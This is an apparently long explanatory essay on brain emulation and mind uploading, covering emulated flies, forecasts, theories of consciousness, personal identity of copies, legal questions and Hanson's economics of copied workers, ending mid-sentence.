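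Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation includes a function that turns internal states into outputs, and Brunton's team trained that function. If it is flexible enough, it can produce the right behaviour from internal states that have little to do with a fly's. Watching the fly walk would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the brain model was correct.

The comparison with Eon is inexact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon Systems describes programs that imitate real flies and links the team set by hand. In both cases, though, most of the skill came from outside the connectome.

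The preprint has gaps too. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the team had not tried one. The worm's nervous system is also good at producing rhythms, and walking is rhythmic. One reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to achieve with behaviour such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how anyone could have discovered that the model was meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain and the right sensory connections.

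Researchers can test how much an emulated fly's wiring matters by scrambling it and retraining the rest of the model. If the fly still walks just as well, the original wiring contributed little to its walking. Researchers can also look for patterns the model wasn't trained to produce. Real flies have a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves round as the animal turns, like a compass needle, and an emulated fly should have one too. They can also silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and compare the effects.

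Tests like these would matter even more for people. Friends and relatives would judge an upload by talking to it, but engineers could connect a poor brain model to a language model trained on the person's messages. The language model could then produce most of the replies, much as the walking program produced the steps of Eon's fly.

### Which will come first?

Hanson's 1994 scenario depended on AI being harder than uploading. He expected it to be harder because he thought engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Machine learning has removed much of that obstacle, since engineers can now train AI systems on huge amounts of data without knowing in detail how they produce their answers. By late 2026 these systems could complete many software projects on their own and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, but nobody had yet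 faithfully emulated a worm's nervous system.

Forecasts for human emulation vary widely. In the 2024 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist expected a worm emulation around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Wissner-Gross expects people to be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). The Verge reports that Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years.

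Eon's dates deserve little weight. The company was raising money, and it had just described a fly as an upload even though the fly depended on someone else's walking program. The neuroscientists' dates could still be much too late. Most respondents do not work on emulation, and in 2024 they may not have foreseen how much AI would speed up research. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a few large projects could change the field's pace considerably.

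In 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts when there will be a computer system with subjective experience. The median answers were a 90% chance that such a system is possible at all, a 20% chance of one by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. These forecasts cover AI systems as well as emulations. A conscious emulated mouse would count, but almost nobody outside Eon expects an emulated mouse by 2030, so nearly all of the 20% must come from AI systems. The figures may be too high, because people who study digital minds are probably more inclined than others to think them likely.

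Which comes first also depends on what counts as a digital mind. If doing most of the intellectual work that people do is enough, AI systems will almost certainly arrive before brain emulations. If a digital mind must be conscious, the order is less certain, because experts could disagree for decades about whether any AI system is conscious.

### How much could AI speed up emulation?

AI is already helping with the most laborious step. According to Januszewski and Jain, Google's researchers recently improved their tracing software by training it partly on synthetic neurons, so people have fewer mistakes to find. AI could also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, write faster simulation software, and choose the most informative experiments, and it might design better microscopes.

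Other steps depend on physical work. Someone has to build the microscopes, perhaps tens of thousands of them, and keep living animals and record from them. A better algorithm might need fewer than the 8,400 worms in the earlier calculation, but it would still need recordings. Experiments that track how synapses change over several days can't be shortened, although researchers could run many at once. Research on people also needs donors, consent and suitable laws.

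Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program, gives a rough estimate of how much AI could shorten the work. Suppose that human emulation would otherwise take a century, as the neuroscientists' median implies. If AI made 90% of the work 100 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take about 11 years. If AI could speed up only half of the work that much, it would still take about 50. Nobody knows which is more realistic. The slow progress with the worm suggests that physical work makes up a large share, since the missing information is mostly about living cells. But AI systems that could run laboratories and build equipment would speed up some of that work too.

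### If AI systems come first

Hanson's point about cheap copying would still hold, but the reason for making uploads would change. Hanson imagined employers copying uploads in huge numbers to do work that no machine could do. If AI systems can already do that work, an upload would have to compete with them, and each running copy would need thousands of chips. Employers would have little reason to pay for that unless customers particularly wanted a human mind.

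People might still want uploads for themselves or their families, as a way to survive death or to keep up with faster machines. Keeping up is a large part of Eon's pitch. Andregg argues that an upload could think as fast as an AI system while keeping a person's values, memories and relationships. If he is right, uploads would matter most while people were still deciding how much power to give AI systems, but they are least likely to be available that early.

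Research intended to bring uploads sooner might produce more capable AI systems first. Andregg also hopes that emulation will reveal the algorithms that evolution discovered, and AI developers could use those algorithms without emulating a whole brain or copying anyone's memories.

If uploads arrived late, AI systems would already be doing most of the work and perhaps using most of the computing power. The number of people who could be uploaded would then depend on whoever controlled the hardware. Humanity's first digital descendants would be AI systems, built by people and shaped by human culture, and copied people might only ever be a small minority of digital minds.

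## Would an emulated brain be conscious?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. For example, its pains hurt, and red looks a certain way to it. Intelligence is about what a system can do, so an upload might hold a job, quarrel with its friends and describe the taste of coffee without feeling anything. A civilisation of such uploads could be rich and inventive but contain nobody who benefits. Wrongly assuming that uploads are not conscious would also be a serious mistake, because the copies that Sotala imagines people editing and deleting might suffer.

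### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version of it for consciousness. He describes a system's organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. Two systems that match in all these respects and are in corresponding states are functional isomorphs. His principle of organisational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious being has exactly the same kind of experiences.

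The match must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. A perfect emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense follows the same internal rule as the brain, so it would nearly be an isomorph.

Functionalism is popular, but only about a third of respondents accepted it in a 2020 survey of philosophers, according to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*.

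### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues by assuming the opposite of his conclusion, that a silicon isomorph of a person would feel nothing, and following the consequences.

1. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. They replace its neighbours too, and carry on until only chips remain.
3. The brain's organisation stays the same throughout, so the person's behaviour does too. At a basketball game, they keep exclaiming at the bright red and yellow uniforms.
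4. By assumption, the person has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end. Somewhere in between, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron, or even a few molecules, can switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If it fades, then at some stage the person sees only a tepid pink but sincerely insists that it is bright red. They are wrong about nearly everything they experience, although their reasoning is as good as ever.
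7. Chalmers finds both outcomes very implausible and concludes that experience would stay as it was.

A second version considers the possibility that the silicon brain has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. If so, replacing some tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference to the person's experience. Surgeons could install a silicon copy of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back, but the person would notice nothing.

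An upload differs from a brain whose neurons have been replaced by chips, because each of a computer's processors updates many neurons in turn. Chalmers extends the argument to cover this difference. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, then letting these people take over one another's neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does the job of every neuron. He argues that if the causal organisation survives every step, so does the experience.

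### How strong are the premises?

The argument that replacing neurons with chips would preserve consciousness assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives reasons to doubt this. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons may also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, which a chip would not need to do. If the replacements change how the brain works, we have no reason to expect consciousness to stay the same.

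Chalmers replies that his principle applies only to systems that have the same organisation. But as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only ordinary brain cells to have that organisation. Chalmers's reply therefore defends the principle but doesn't show that anyone could make a conscious upload. An emulation that lacked long-term plasticity would not have the same organisation as the original brain. It might still be conscious, since people with severe amnesia are, but the replacement argument could not show that it was.

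Another premise is that a rational, attentive person could not be so wrong about their own experience. Seth points out that people often fail to notice large changes in what they see. But according to the blog post, those are changes people aren't attending to, whereas Chalmers's subject is looking straight at the colour.

The argument is probably weakest where it relies on the half-replaced person's reports of being conscious. Anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious will not believe the finished robot when it claims to be. The half-replaced person makes the same claims, and the surgeons chose the chips so that those claims would not change. Chalmers's confidence in such reports comes from ordinary people, whose brains are all made of the same material.

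John Searle, a philosopher who opposed functionalism, imagined a different outcome, in which the patient goes blind, tries to cry out, and hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers has a good answer. The patient's horror would be a new belief, and something in the brain would have to carry it, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

Chalmers's argument shows that anyone who rejects his principle must accept something strange, either that experience can jump suddenly or that sane people can be badly mistaken about what they feel. He does not claim to have proved the principle.

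### Does a simulated storm make anything wet?

Searle also objected that simulating a process does not produce its effects. A computer that models a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. He held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs cause digestion, so a computer running a model of a brain would have only a model of consciousness. In his better-known Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and does it well enough to pass for a speaker. Because the person still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

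But simulating some processes does carry them out. A simulated calculator really adds, as a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out. Seth accepts that simulating a computation can be the same as performing it, and says the issue is whether consciousness is a computation. The storm comparison therefore can't settle the argument, because it applies only if consciousness is more like rain than like addition.

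Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a computer would have to share with a brain to have the same experience. Their criterion is internal causal organisation, so matching the brain's outputs is not enough. A film of a brain and a stored connectome both fail. So does a giant table that lists the right response to every possible input, because interfering with its parts would not have the same effects as interfering with the brain's. They show that if consciousness depends only on this organisation, a machine with the same organisation has the same experience. They acknowledge that this result follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether its premise about consciousness is true.

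Real emulations would contain errors, so Kanai and Ma also give an approximate version:

d_Q ≤ L·d_K

Here d_K measures how far the machine's organisation differs from the brain's, d_Q measures how far its experience differs, and L is a constant. If L is small, an emulation with small errors would have nearly the same experience as the original. If L is huge, a slight error could change its experience completely. Nobody knows how to measure either distance or L.

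### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a physical system's cause-effect structure, meaning the ways its parts constrain one another. The quantity Φ measures how far the whole system is irreducible to its separate parts. According to IIT, a network in which signals only travel forwards is not conscious.

According to integrated information theory, software is irrelevant to consciousness because only the physical machine has the required kind of causes and effects. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer is built from modules and would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it ran. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

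Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to pairs of small systems built from simple on/off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other perfectly. According to IIT, the two did not have equivalent experiences, regardless of what the simulated system did.

Unlike Searle's objection, IIT does not make consciousness depend on biology. It implies that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Chalmers's patient might therefore stay conscious as chips replaced their neurons, but lose consciousness when someone moved the whole model to a data centre.

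Critics question how IIT divides a system into parts. The theory requires finding the division with the highest Φ, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up Chalmers's question of why no division of an ordinary computer should have a high Φ. Kanai and Ma argue that treating the hardware elements as the basic units is itself a choice made by an outside observer. They also question IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that rule, a simulated brain might be conscious at its own scale, regardless of what was happening in the circuits running it.

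Findlay and colleagues' result shows what IIT implies, but it does not show that IIT is true. The theory is still a serious problem for uploading because, if it is true, reproducing a brain's functions perfectly would not make an emulation conscious.

### Biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He does not claim that consciousness requires carbon, so an artificial system that was alive in the relevant sense might be conscious.

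Seth argues, in part, that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. Programs can move between computers because the machines constantly correct errors, which takes energy. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they work this way. What a brain computes may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it, in which case a scan would not find a separate program to copy. A computer could still simulate the tissue, but Seth thinks the computations would be different and perhaps inexact.

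The other part concerns what experience is for. Seth holds that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting those guesses. Its most basic guesses are about the state of the body and help keep the body alive. Seth traces this self-maintenance down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves, and suggests that all experience may rest on a formless feeling of being alive. On this view, a computer has no such feeling because it does not rebuild itself. Seth adds that he may be entirely wrong.

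Most critics who have published replies accept that brains differ from computers but question why the difference matters. Leonard Dung points out that Seth needs a feature that only living things have and that consciousness requires, and argues that Seth never shows that consciousness requires it. Matthias Michel observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves in the way Seth describes, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that engineers could build most of Seth's features into machines. Biological naturalists would then have to count those machines as alive or keep switching to whatever features machines still lacked.

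Godfrey-Smith (2025), though an ally, objects to the theory. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, he doubts that avoiding surprises is the basic aim of living things. A male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises by staying in his den, but then he would never mate.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes the claim that computers can't do the right things from the claim that they are made of the wrong stuff. Most of Seth's evidence supports the first claim, so it is a reason to doubt that an emulation would be faithful. Researchers can investigate that doubt by finding out which details matter. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that a complete emulation would still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel allows that this is possible but thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts it.

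### Faithful copies and other designs

Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience applies to a faithful emulation of a brain, but it doesn't settle whether a digital mind of some other design would be conscious. Someone could be confident that a faithful upload of their sister would feel pain and still have no idea whether a language model does.

| View | Faithful emulation on an ordinary computer | Digital mind of a different design |
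|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance | Conscious | Left open |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no experience | Depends on the hardware, not the program |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not conscious | Probably not, unless in some sense alive |

To judge an AI system, a functionalist needs to know which parts of human organisation consciousness depends on. In global workspace theory, it depends on the sharing of information across the whole system, while in higher-order theories it depends on a mind's representations of its own states. A machine could have one of these features without the other, so functionalists who agree about uploads could still disagree about that machine.

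Uploads would not remain faithful copies forever. Suppose an owner edits one so that it never gets bored, and it still works and talks much as before. The edit may have removed only boredom, or it may have dulled other feelings as well. The replacement argument doesn't show which, because it applies only while the organisation stays the same. After many edits, or many generations of selection, an upload's descendants might be as unlike a human as any AI system. Their human ancestry would then be poor evidence that they felt anything. Whether selection would tend to preserve feeling is a separate question.

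### What could settle it?

Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not help. A faithful copy of a person who says "I'm conscious" will say so too, whether or not it feels anything, because it has the same internal processes that lead the person to say it. Its claim should therefore not change anyone's mind. If it denied being conscious, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the copying. Chalmers sees no point in having the switch installed in his own head, because he already knows he would report no change. He expects the experience would make him even more convinced of his principle, but accepts that it would not prove it. Other people would have only his report to go on, and flipping the switch could not change what he reported.

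AI systems that learn from human writing also learn how people talk about experience. If a system had never encountered such talk and began to describe an inner life unprompted, that would be more interesting as evidence of consciousness. An upload could never be tested this way, because it would remember being human.

Studies of living brains could change how likely it seems that an emulation would be conscious. Seth describes measures of whether activity at one scale can be predicted without knowing the details below it. If neurons' activity were predictable without tracking their molecules, an emulation would lose less by omitting those molecules, and Seth's doubts about copying would weaken. Researchers can also compare brain activity during conscious and unconscious perception. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the dispute between IIT and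 functionalism depends on how well each explains human consciousness, and that more sophisticated AI will not resolve it.

If IIT explained human experience far better than its rivals, we would have more reason to believe what it implies about computers. But every human brain is both alive and organised like a brain, so a theory could pass every test on people without showing which of the two is needed for consciousness.

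## Would an upload be the same person as the original?

Even if copying a brain's organisation into software preserves consciousness, the upload may not be the same person as the original. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin's brain has the same organisation as his and produces the same kind of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would not survive.

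This question is about what philosophers call numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. When people say that a woman is "a different person" since her illness, they mean that she has changed. Someone about to be scanned wants to know whether she will still exist afterwards.

### One woman and two uploads

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a woman named Ruth without harming it, which nobody knows how to do. They load the scan into two computers and start both. Ruth gets up and goes home to her husband. The uploads, Ada and Bea, both remember Ruth's wedding and lying down in the scanner, and each is sure that she is Ruth.

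They can't both be right, because identity holds only between a thing and itself.

1. Suppose the woman who lay down in the scanner is the same person as Ada, and also the same person as Bea.
2. If a = b and a = c, then b = c. So Ada and Bea are the same person.
3. But Ada and Bea soon have different experiences, and a technician could delete Ada while Bea carried on. They are two people.
4. So at least one of them is not the woman who lay down.

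The same reasoning applies to the woman who went home. If she is Ruth, neither upload is. Destroying Ruth's brain during the scan would not solve the problem, because Ada and Bea would still be two people with equal claims to being Ruth.

Asking the uploads wouldn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that builds a perfect duplicate of whoever steps inside. The original and the duplicate wake in identical boxes, each convinced that she is the original, and neither can find out whether she is right. Ada would be in the same position if she woke in a convincing enough simulation of the scanning room.

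### What the main theories imply

On bodily theories, Ruth exists as long as her living body or brain does. On psychological theories, she exists as long as her memories, beliefs and preferences continue, with each stage causing the next. On further-fact theories, neither kind of continuity settles whether she still exists, perhaps because a person is a soul.

| Theory | Destructive scan, one upload | Non-destructive scan, two uploads | Gradual replacement by chips |
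|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Ruth dies | Ruth is the woman who goes home | Ruth dies at some stage |
| Psychological | Ruth survives, if copying is the right kind of cause | Depends on the rule for copies | Ruth survives |
| Further-fact | No definite answer | No definite answer | No definite answer |

Bodily theories give the clearest answers about scanning, but it is hard to tell from them when gradual replacement would kill someone. If Ruth is a living organism, she might survive with an artificial brain, as people survive with artificial hearts, and die only when the program was moved to a computer outside her body.

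Psychological theories need a rule for copies. The most common one says that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues her psychology. If copying a brain's contents counts as continuing its owner's psychology, this rule has the strange implication that Ruth could get up from the scanner unharmed and then stop existing when a technician in another room started her upload, Ada. Another rule says that she survives as whoever continues her most closely. If the scan left her unharmed, that would be the woman who goes home. If it destroyed her brain and produced only one upload, it would be that upload. If it produced both Ada and Bea, they would continue her equally closely.

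On a further-fact theory, Ruth might be any one of the three women or none of them, and no test could show which is true. The woman who goes home would presumably be the best guess.

Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds a copy from new matter. Among those who held a psychological view of personal identity, 67% called this survival and 22% death. The figures were 12% and 70% among those who held a biological view, and 33% and 47% among those who held a further-fact view.

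### Does identity matter?

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, argues that nothing important depends on which of the later people is the original. He imagines surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body. Both people who wake have the man's character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so the man would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. Transplanting the other half as well doesn't affect the first, so Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares regarding the operation as death to regarding a drug that doubles your lifespan as death, the only difference being that the operation's extra years run at the same time.

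The man can't be identical to both people, yet his relation to each contains everything he could want from survival. Parfit concludes that what matters is mainly psychological continuity, which, unlike identity, can connect one person to several and can be a matter of degree. On this view, if the scan had destroyed Ruth's brain, she would have had what matters in survival twice over. An upload who agreed with Parfit might not much mind being deleted if a recent copy of her survived.

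Parfit's argument assumes that a person would survive one successful transplant. He accepts that people who disagree are not making a mistake, and says he would need a different case to persuade them. A transplanted half-brain is part of the original, whereas a computer running a model of a brain contains none of it. So if Ruth already thinks she would survive one upload, the argument gives her a good reason not to fear a second, but it doesn't show that she would survive the first.

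Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, tried to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters. He held that when a person divides, there were two people all along, who shared their early lives as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Ruth would then have been three people before the scan, or a million if technicians eventually started a million uploads of her. This view is consistent, but it makes the number of people alive today depend on how many copies someone will make later.

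### Can one person become two?

Michael Cerullo argues that consciousness can branch. Under his theory of branching identity, Ruth's stream of consciousness continues in the woman who goes home, in Ada and in Bea, as long as each has at least half of Ruth's psychological structure. He bases this threshold on people who live with one hemisphere of the brain.

Part of Cerullo's case is a thought experiment in which tiny machines take over the work of Ruth's neurons and hand it back, switching every 30 milliseconds, less than the length of the briefest conscious moment. If only the original brain could continue her consciousness, one person might end and another begin in the middle of a single experience without anyone noticing. Cerullo finds this absurd. But a critic could reply that the start or end of a person need not feel like anything, so the lack of a noticeable change proves little.

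Branching identity also conflicts with the ordinary logic of identity, under which Ada and Bea could not both be Ruth without being the same person as each other. On this theory, both continue Ruth, but after the split neither continues the other. This makes the theory hard to distinguish from Parfit's, except that it adds a claim about consciousness that nobody knows how to test.

Cerullo recommends destroying the original brain so that no branch is left behind to die, but this doesn't seem to follow. If all three women continue Ruth, destroying one of them as soon as the scan ends takes away years Ruth would otherwise have had.

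Another way to allow copies is to think of a person as like a novel, which is one work however many copies are printed. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses this distinction between a type (the novel) and its tokens (the printed copies) to make sense of branching. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in the way a novel is, and that the leading theories of identity assume they are not. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a novel loses nothing when someone burns one copy, whereas Ada would lose the rest of her life if a technician deleted her, and it would be little comfort to her that Bea was still running.

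### Is the upload only a copy?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that Ruth is the woman who goes home and that the uploads are other people. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, published in Nautilus, she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour. Jake pays a company to transfer him into an android and looks forward to his new life. After the scan, he is still in his own body and still dying, while the android begins that life.

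Schneider concludes that having the same mental pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. She suggests a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake's path continues as he walks out of the laboratory, whereas the android's begins somewhere else. This condition rules out survival by scanning, even when the original brain is destroyed.

According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who shares many of the hopes behind uploading, argues that people who expect a "transfer" are treating the mind as a separate substance that could travel. In fact, technicians would only use information about one object to build another. This is a good objection to the word "transfer", but it doesn't refute Parfit, whose view doesn't require anything to travel.

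Chalmers gives an argument for pessimism like Schneider's. If Ruth's brain survives the scan, the upload is not Ruth. Destroying her brain changes nothing about the upload, so the upload is not Ruth then either. One reply is that Ruth survives as her closest continuer, but then whether the upload is Ruth depends on what happens to a different body, perhaps in another city. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the scan as a division, in which Ruth survives both as the woman who goes home and as the upload.

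His argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement, an idea also used in the debate about whether chips could support experience. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Ruth's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job.

1. Losing 1% of her original brain does not end Ruth's existence, so after each month she is the same person as the month before.
2. Identity carries over from step to step, so after 100 months she is still Ruth.
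3. Speed should make no difference in principle, so she would also survive if the process took hours, minutes or seconds.
4. Replacing the whole brain at once is only the limit of going faster, so she would survive that too.

A pessimist can reject the first step by saying that survival comes in degrees and that Ruth slowly fades away. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and few people think this gradually kills them. The last step is easier to reject. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is still the same ship, but that a replica built from scratch is a new one. Identity may depend on the intermediate stages. Chalmers is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, but although he leans towards optimism, he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

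Gradual replacement only postpones the problem of copies. Once Ruth ran as software, a technician could start a second copy of her, and sending her to another computer would mean copying the file and deleting the old one. If she believed she would survive gradual replacement but not copying, she would have to avoid network travel and could not count on a backup to save her, so she would lose much of what makes uploading attractive.

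Most philosophers who have an opinion doubt that a person would survive uploading. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which about 1,000 philosophers considered whether someone whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would survive. Of these, 27.5% leaned towards survival and 54.2% towards death. The split was much closer for the teletransporter, with 35.2% leaning towards survival and 40.1% towards death. Some of the extra pessimism about uploading probably comes from doubts that an upload would be conscious, since a teletransported person would still have a living brain.

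### Property, marriage, punishment and votes

Courts would need rules for copies even if philosophers never agreed on whether a copy is the same person. If Ruth owned a house and still owed money on it when she was copied, a court might have to decide who owns the house and who owes the debt. Hanson imagines, for simplicity, that the original keeps her unique possessions, her spouse and her job, and that a copy starts without them. In *Mindscan*, the contracts instead give Jake's possessions to the android, and Jake loses his legal identity and goes to live in a colony on the moon.

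Ruth could choose either arrangement before the scan, but it is unclear whether her signature would bind Ada. If Ada is Ruth, she agreed to the terms but also has a claim to the house. If Ada is somebody else, she has no claim to the house, but she did not agree to the terms.

When the scan destroys the original, the law could treat Ada and Bea as heirs and divide the house between them. They would have to inherit the mortgage too, because otherwise people could escape their creditors by uploading. If each owed the full amount separately, the bank would collect twice. Sharing the debt, as business partners do, seems fairer. For new borrowing, Hanson suggests that lenders might lend to a whole family of copies, or refuse anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted.

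Marriage is harder to divide. Ada and Bea would both remember marrying Ruth's husband and might both love him. Ruth could stay married to him only if she survives. If she doesn't, the law could recognise two marriages or none, or let him, Ada and Bea decide. He might regard himself as a widower.

Crimes committed before the scan raise the same problem as debts. If Ruth had killed someone and then uploaded destructively, letting both uploads go free would allow murderers to escape punishment by uploading. Imprisoning both would double the punishment, although each would remember committing the crime. If Ada commits a crime after the split, courts would ordinarily punish only her. But Bea might have the same face and voice, so investigators might struggle to tell which of them did it.

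Hanson suggests that the law could hold all copies of a mind responsible for what any one of them does. Courts would impose fines where possible, and a family of copies could buy insurance against them. If a family has 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of committing an offence with a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, or $100 per copy. Families would also have a reason to watch their members. But copies of one mind might give in to the same temptation, so an insurer could face hundreds of claims at once. Insurance also can't replace a prison sentence, so for serious crimes the rule would punish people who had done nothing. Hanson calls the idea workable but perhaps not the best.

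He also expects that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, though large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them. If every copy had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by paying for enough copies of a loyal supporter. If each family had a single vote, Ada would have to share hers with Bea even if they had lived apart for decades and no longer agreed about anything. Making new copies wait several years to vote would prevent last-minute copying before an election, but it would not stop a candidate who planned far enough ahead.

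## What happens to population and wages when minds can be copied?

Most copies of uploads would probably exist to work. An employer who needed a thousand good lawyers could find one, copy her a thousand times and have the whole staff ready the same day. Hanson worked out the consequences in his 1994 essay and in the book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems", short for emulations.

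### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone who offers to pay for a copy of her. If she doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, she will agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. That depends largely on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

If lawyers earn well above the lowest income at which a lawyer would agree to another copy, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware. The copy can repay the loan out of her wages and still be glad to exist. Lenders can keep making this offer, but each new lawyer adds competition and lowers pay a little, so copying stops only when pay falls to that minimum.

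Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones would be enough to push wages down. Today, a lawyer who is happy to work for very little hardly affects what other lawyers earn, because she can do only one job. Copies of an upload with the same attitude could fill every job in the profession. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 uploaded lawyers refuse to make copies that would earn less than $100,000 a year, and the other ten accept $25,000. Pay will fall towards $25,000, and nearly all lawyers will be copies of those ten.

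The willing uploads must also compete with one another. If there were only one, or if all ten made a pact, they could limit the number of copies and keep pay high. Hanson expects some families of copies to do this, much as software companies charge far more for a program than an extra copy costs them. He also expects pay to fall more slowly in physical jobs, such as janitor, than in jobs like programming, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

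### What a copy would earn

A simple formula gives the wage, w, that competition would tend to produce:

w = h + e + T/(nY) + m

Here h is the yearly rent on the hardware, e is the yearly cost of energy and cooling, and T is the cost of training one upload for the job. Employers spread the training cost over n copies, who each work for Y years. The last term, m, is the pay beyond their costs that the least demanding capable uploads require. The formula ignores interest.

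Suppose hardware costs $10,000 a year. Hanson expects energy and cooling to cost about as much as the hardware. If training costs $1 million, each copy works for ten years, and m is zero, the wage depends on the number of copies as follows.

| Copies sharing the training | Training cost per copy per year | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $20,100 |
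| 100,000 | $1 | $20,001 |

Talent would no longer be scarce, because the best lawyer in the world could be as common as any other lawyer. A passage from the book, reprinted by Econlib, predicts that most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because lawyers would no longer cost much more. The passage calls these wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

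How close wages would get to subsistence depends on m. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of running costs once a thousand people had been scanned and engineers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. In the example, wages could then be as high as $80,000. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, Bayesian Investor asks whether he means 1% above subsistence or 50%, and thinks he hints at 50%. At 1%, an upload would have to work 99% of the time to cover its running costs, but at 50% it could take a third of its time off.

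Hardware is far too expensive for this. An upload would need at least 12,500 chips, so if each rents for $2 an hour, running one upload would cost at least $219 million a year. That cost would have to fall roughly 10,000-fold to match the example. Until then, only a few extremely valuable workers would be worth copying.

### Would the workers be free?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepts that Malthus would be right about copied minds, but expects the copies to be slaves. In his main review for Econlib, he argues that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Writing again on Econlib in July 2016, he describes how an employer might control them. The employer makes a few dozen copies, uses life-or-death incentives to find out how well they can work, and then threatens every later copy with horrible pain if it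 does worse.

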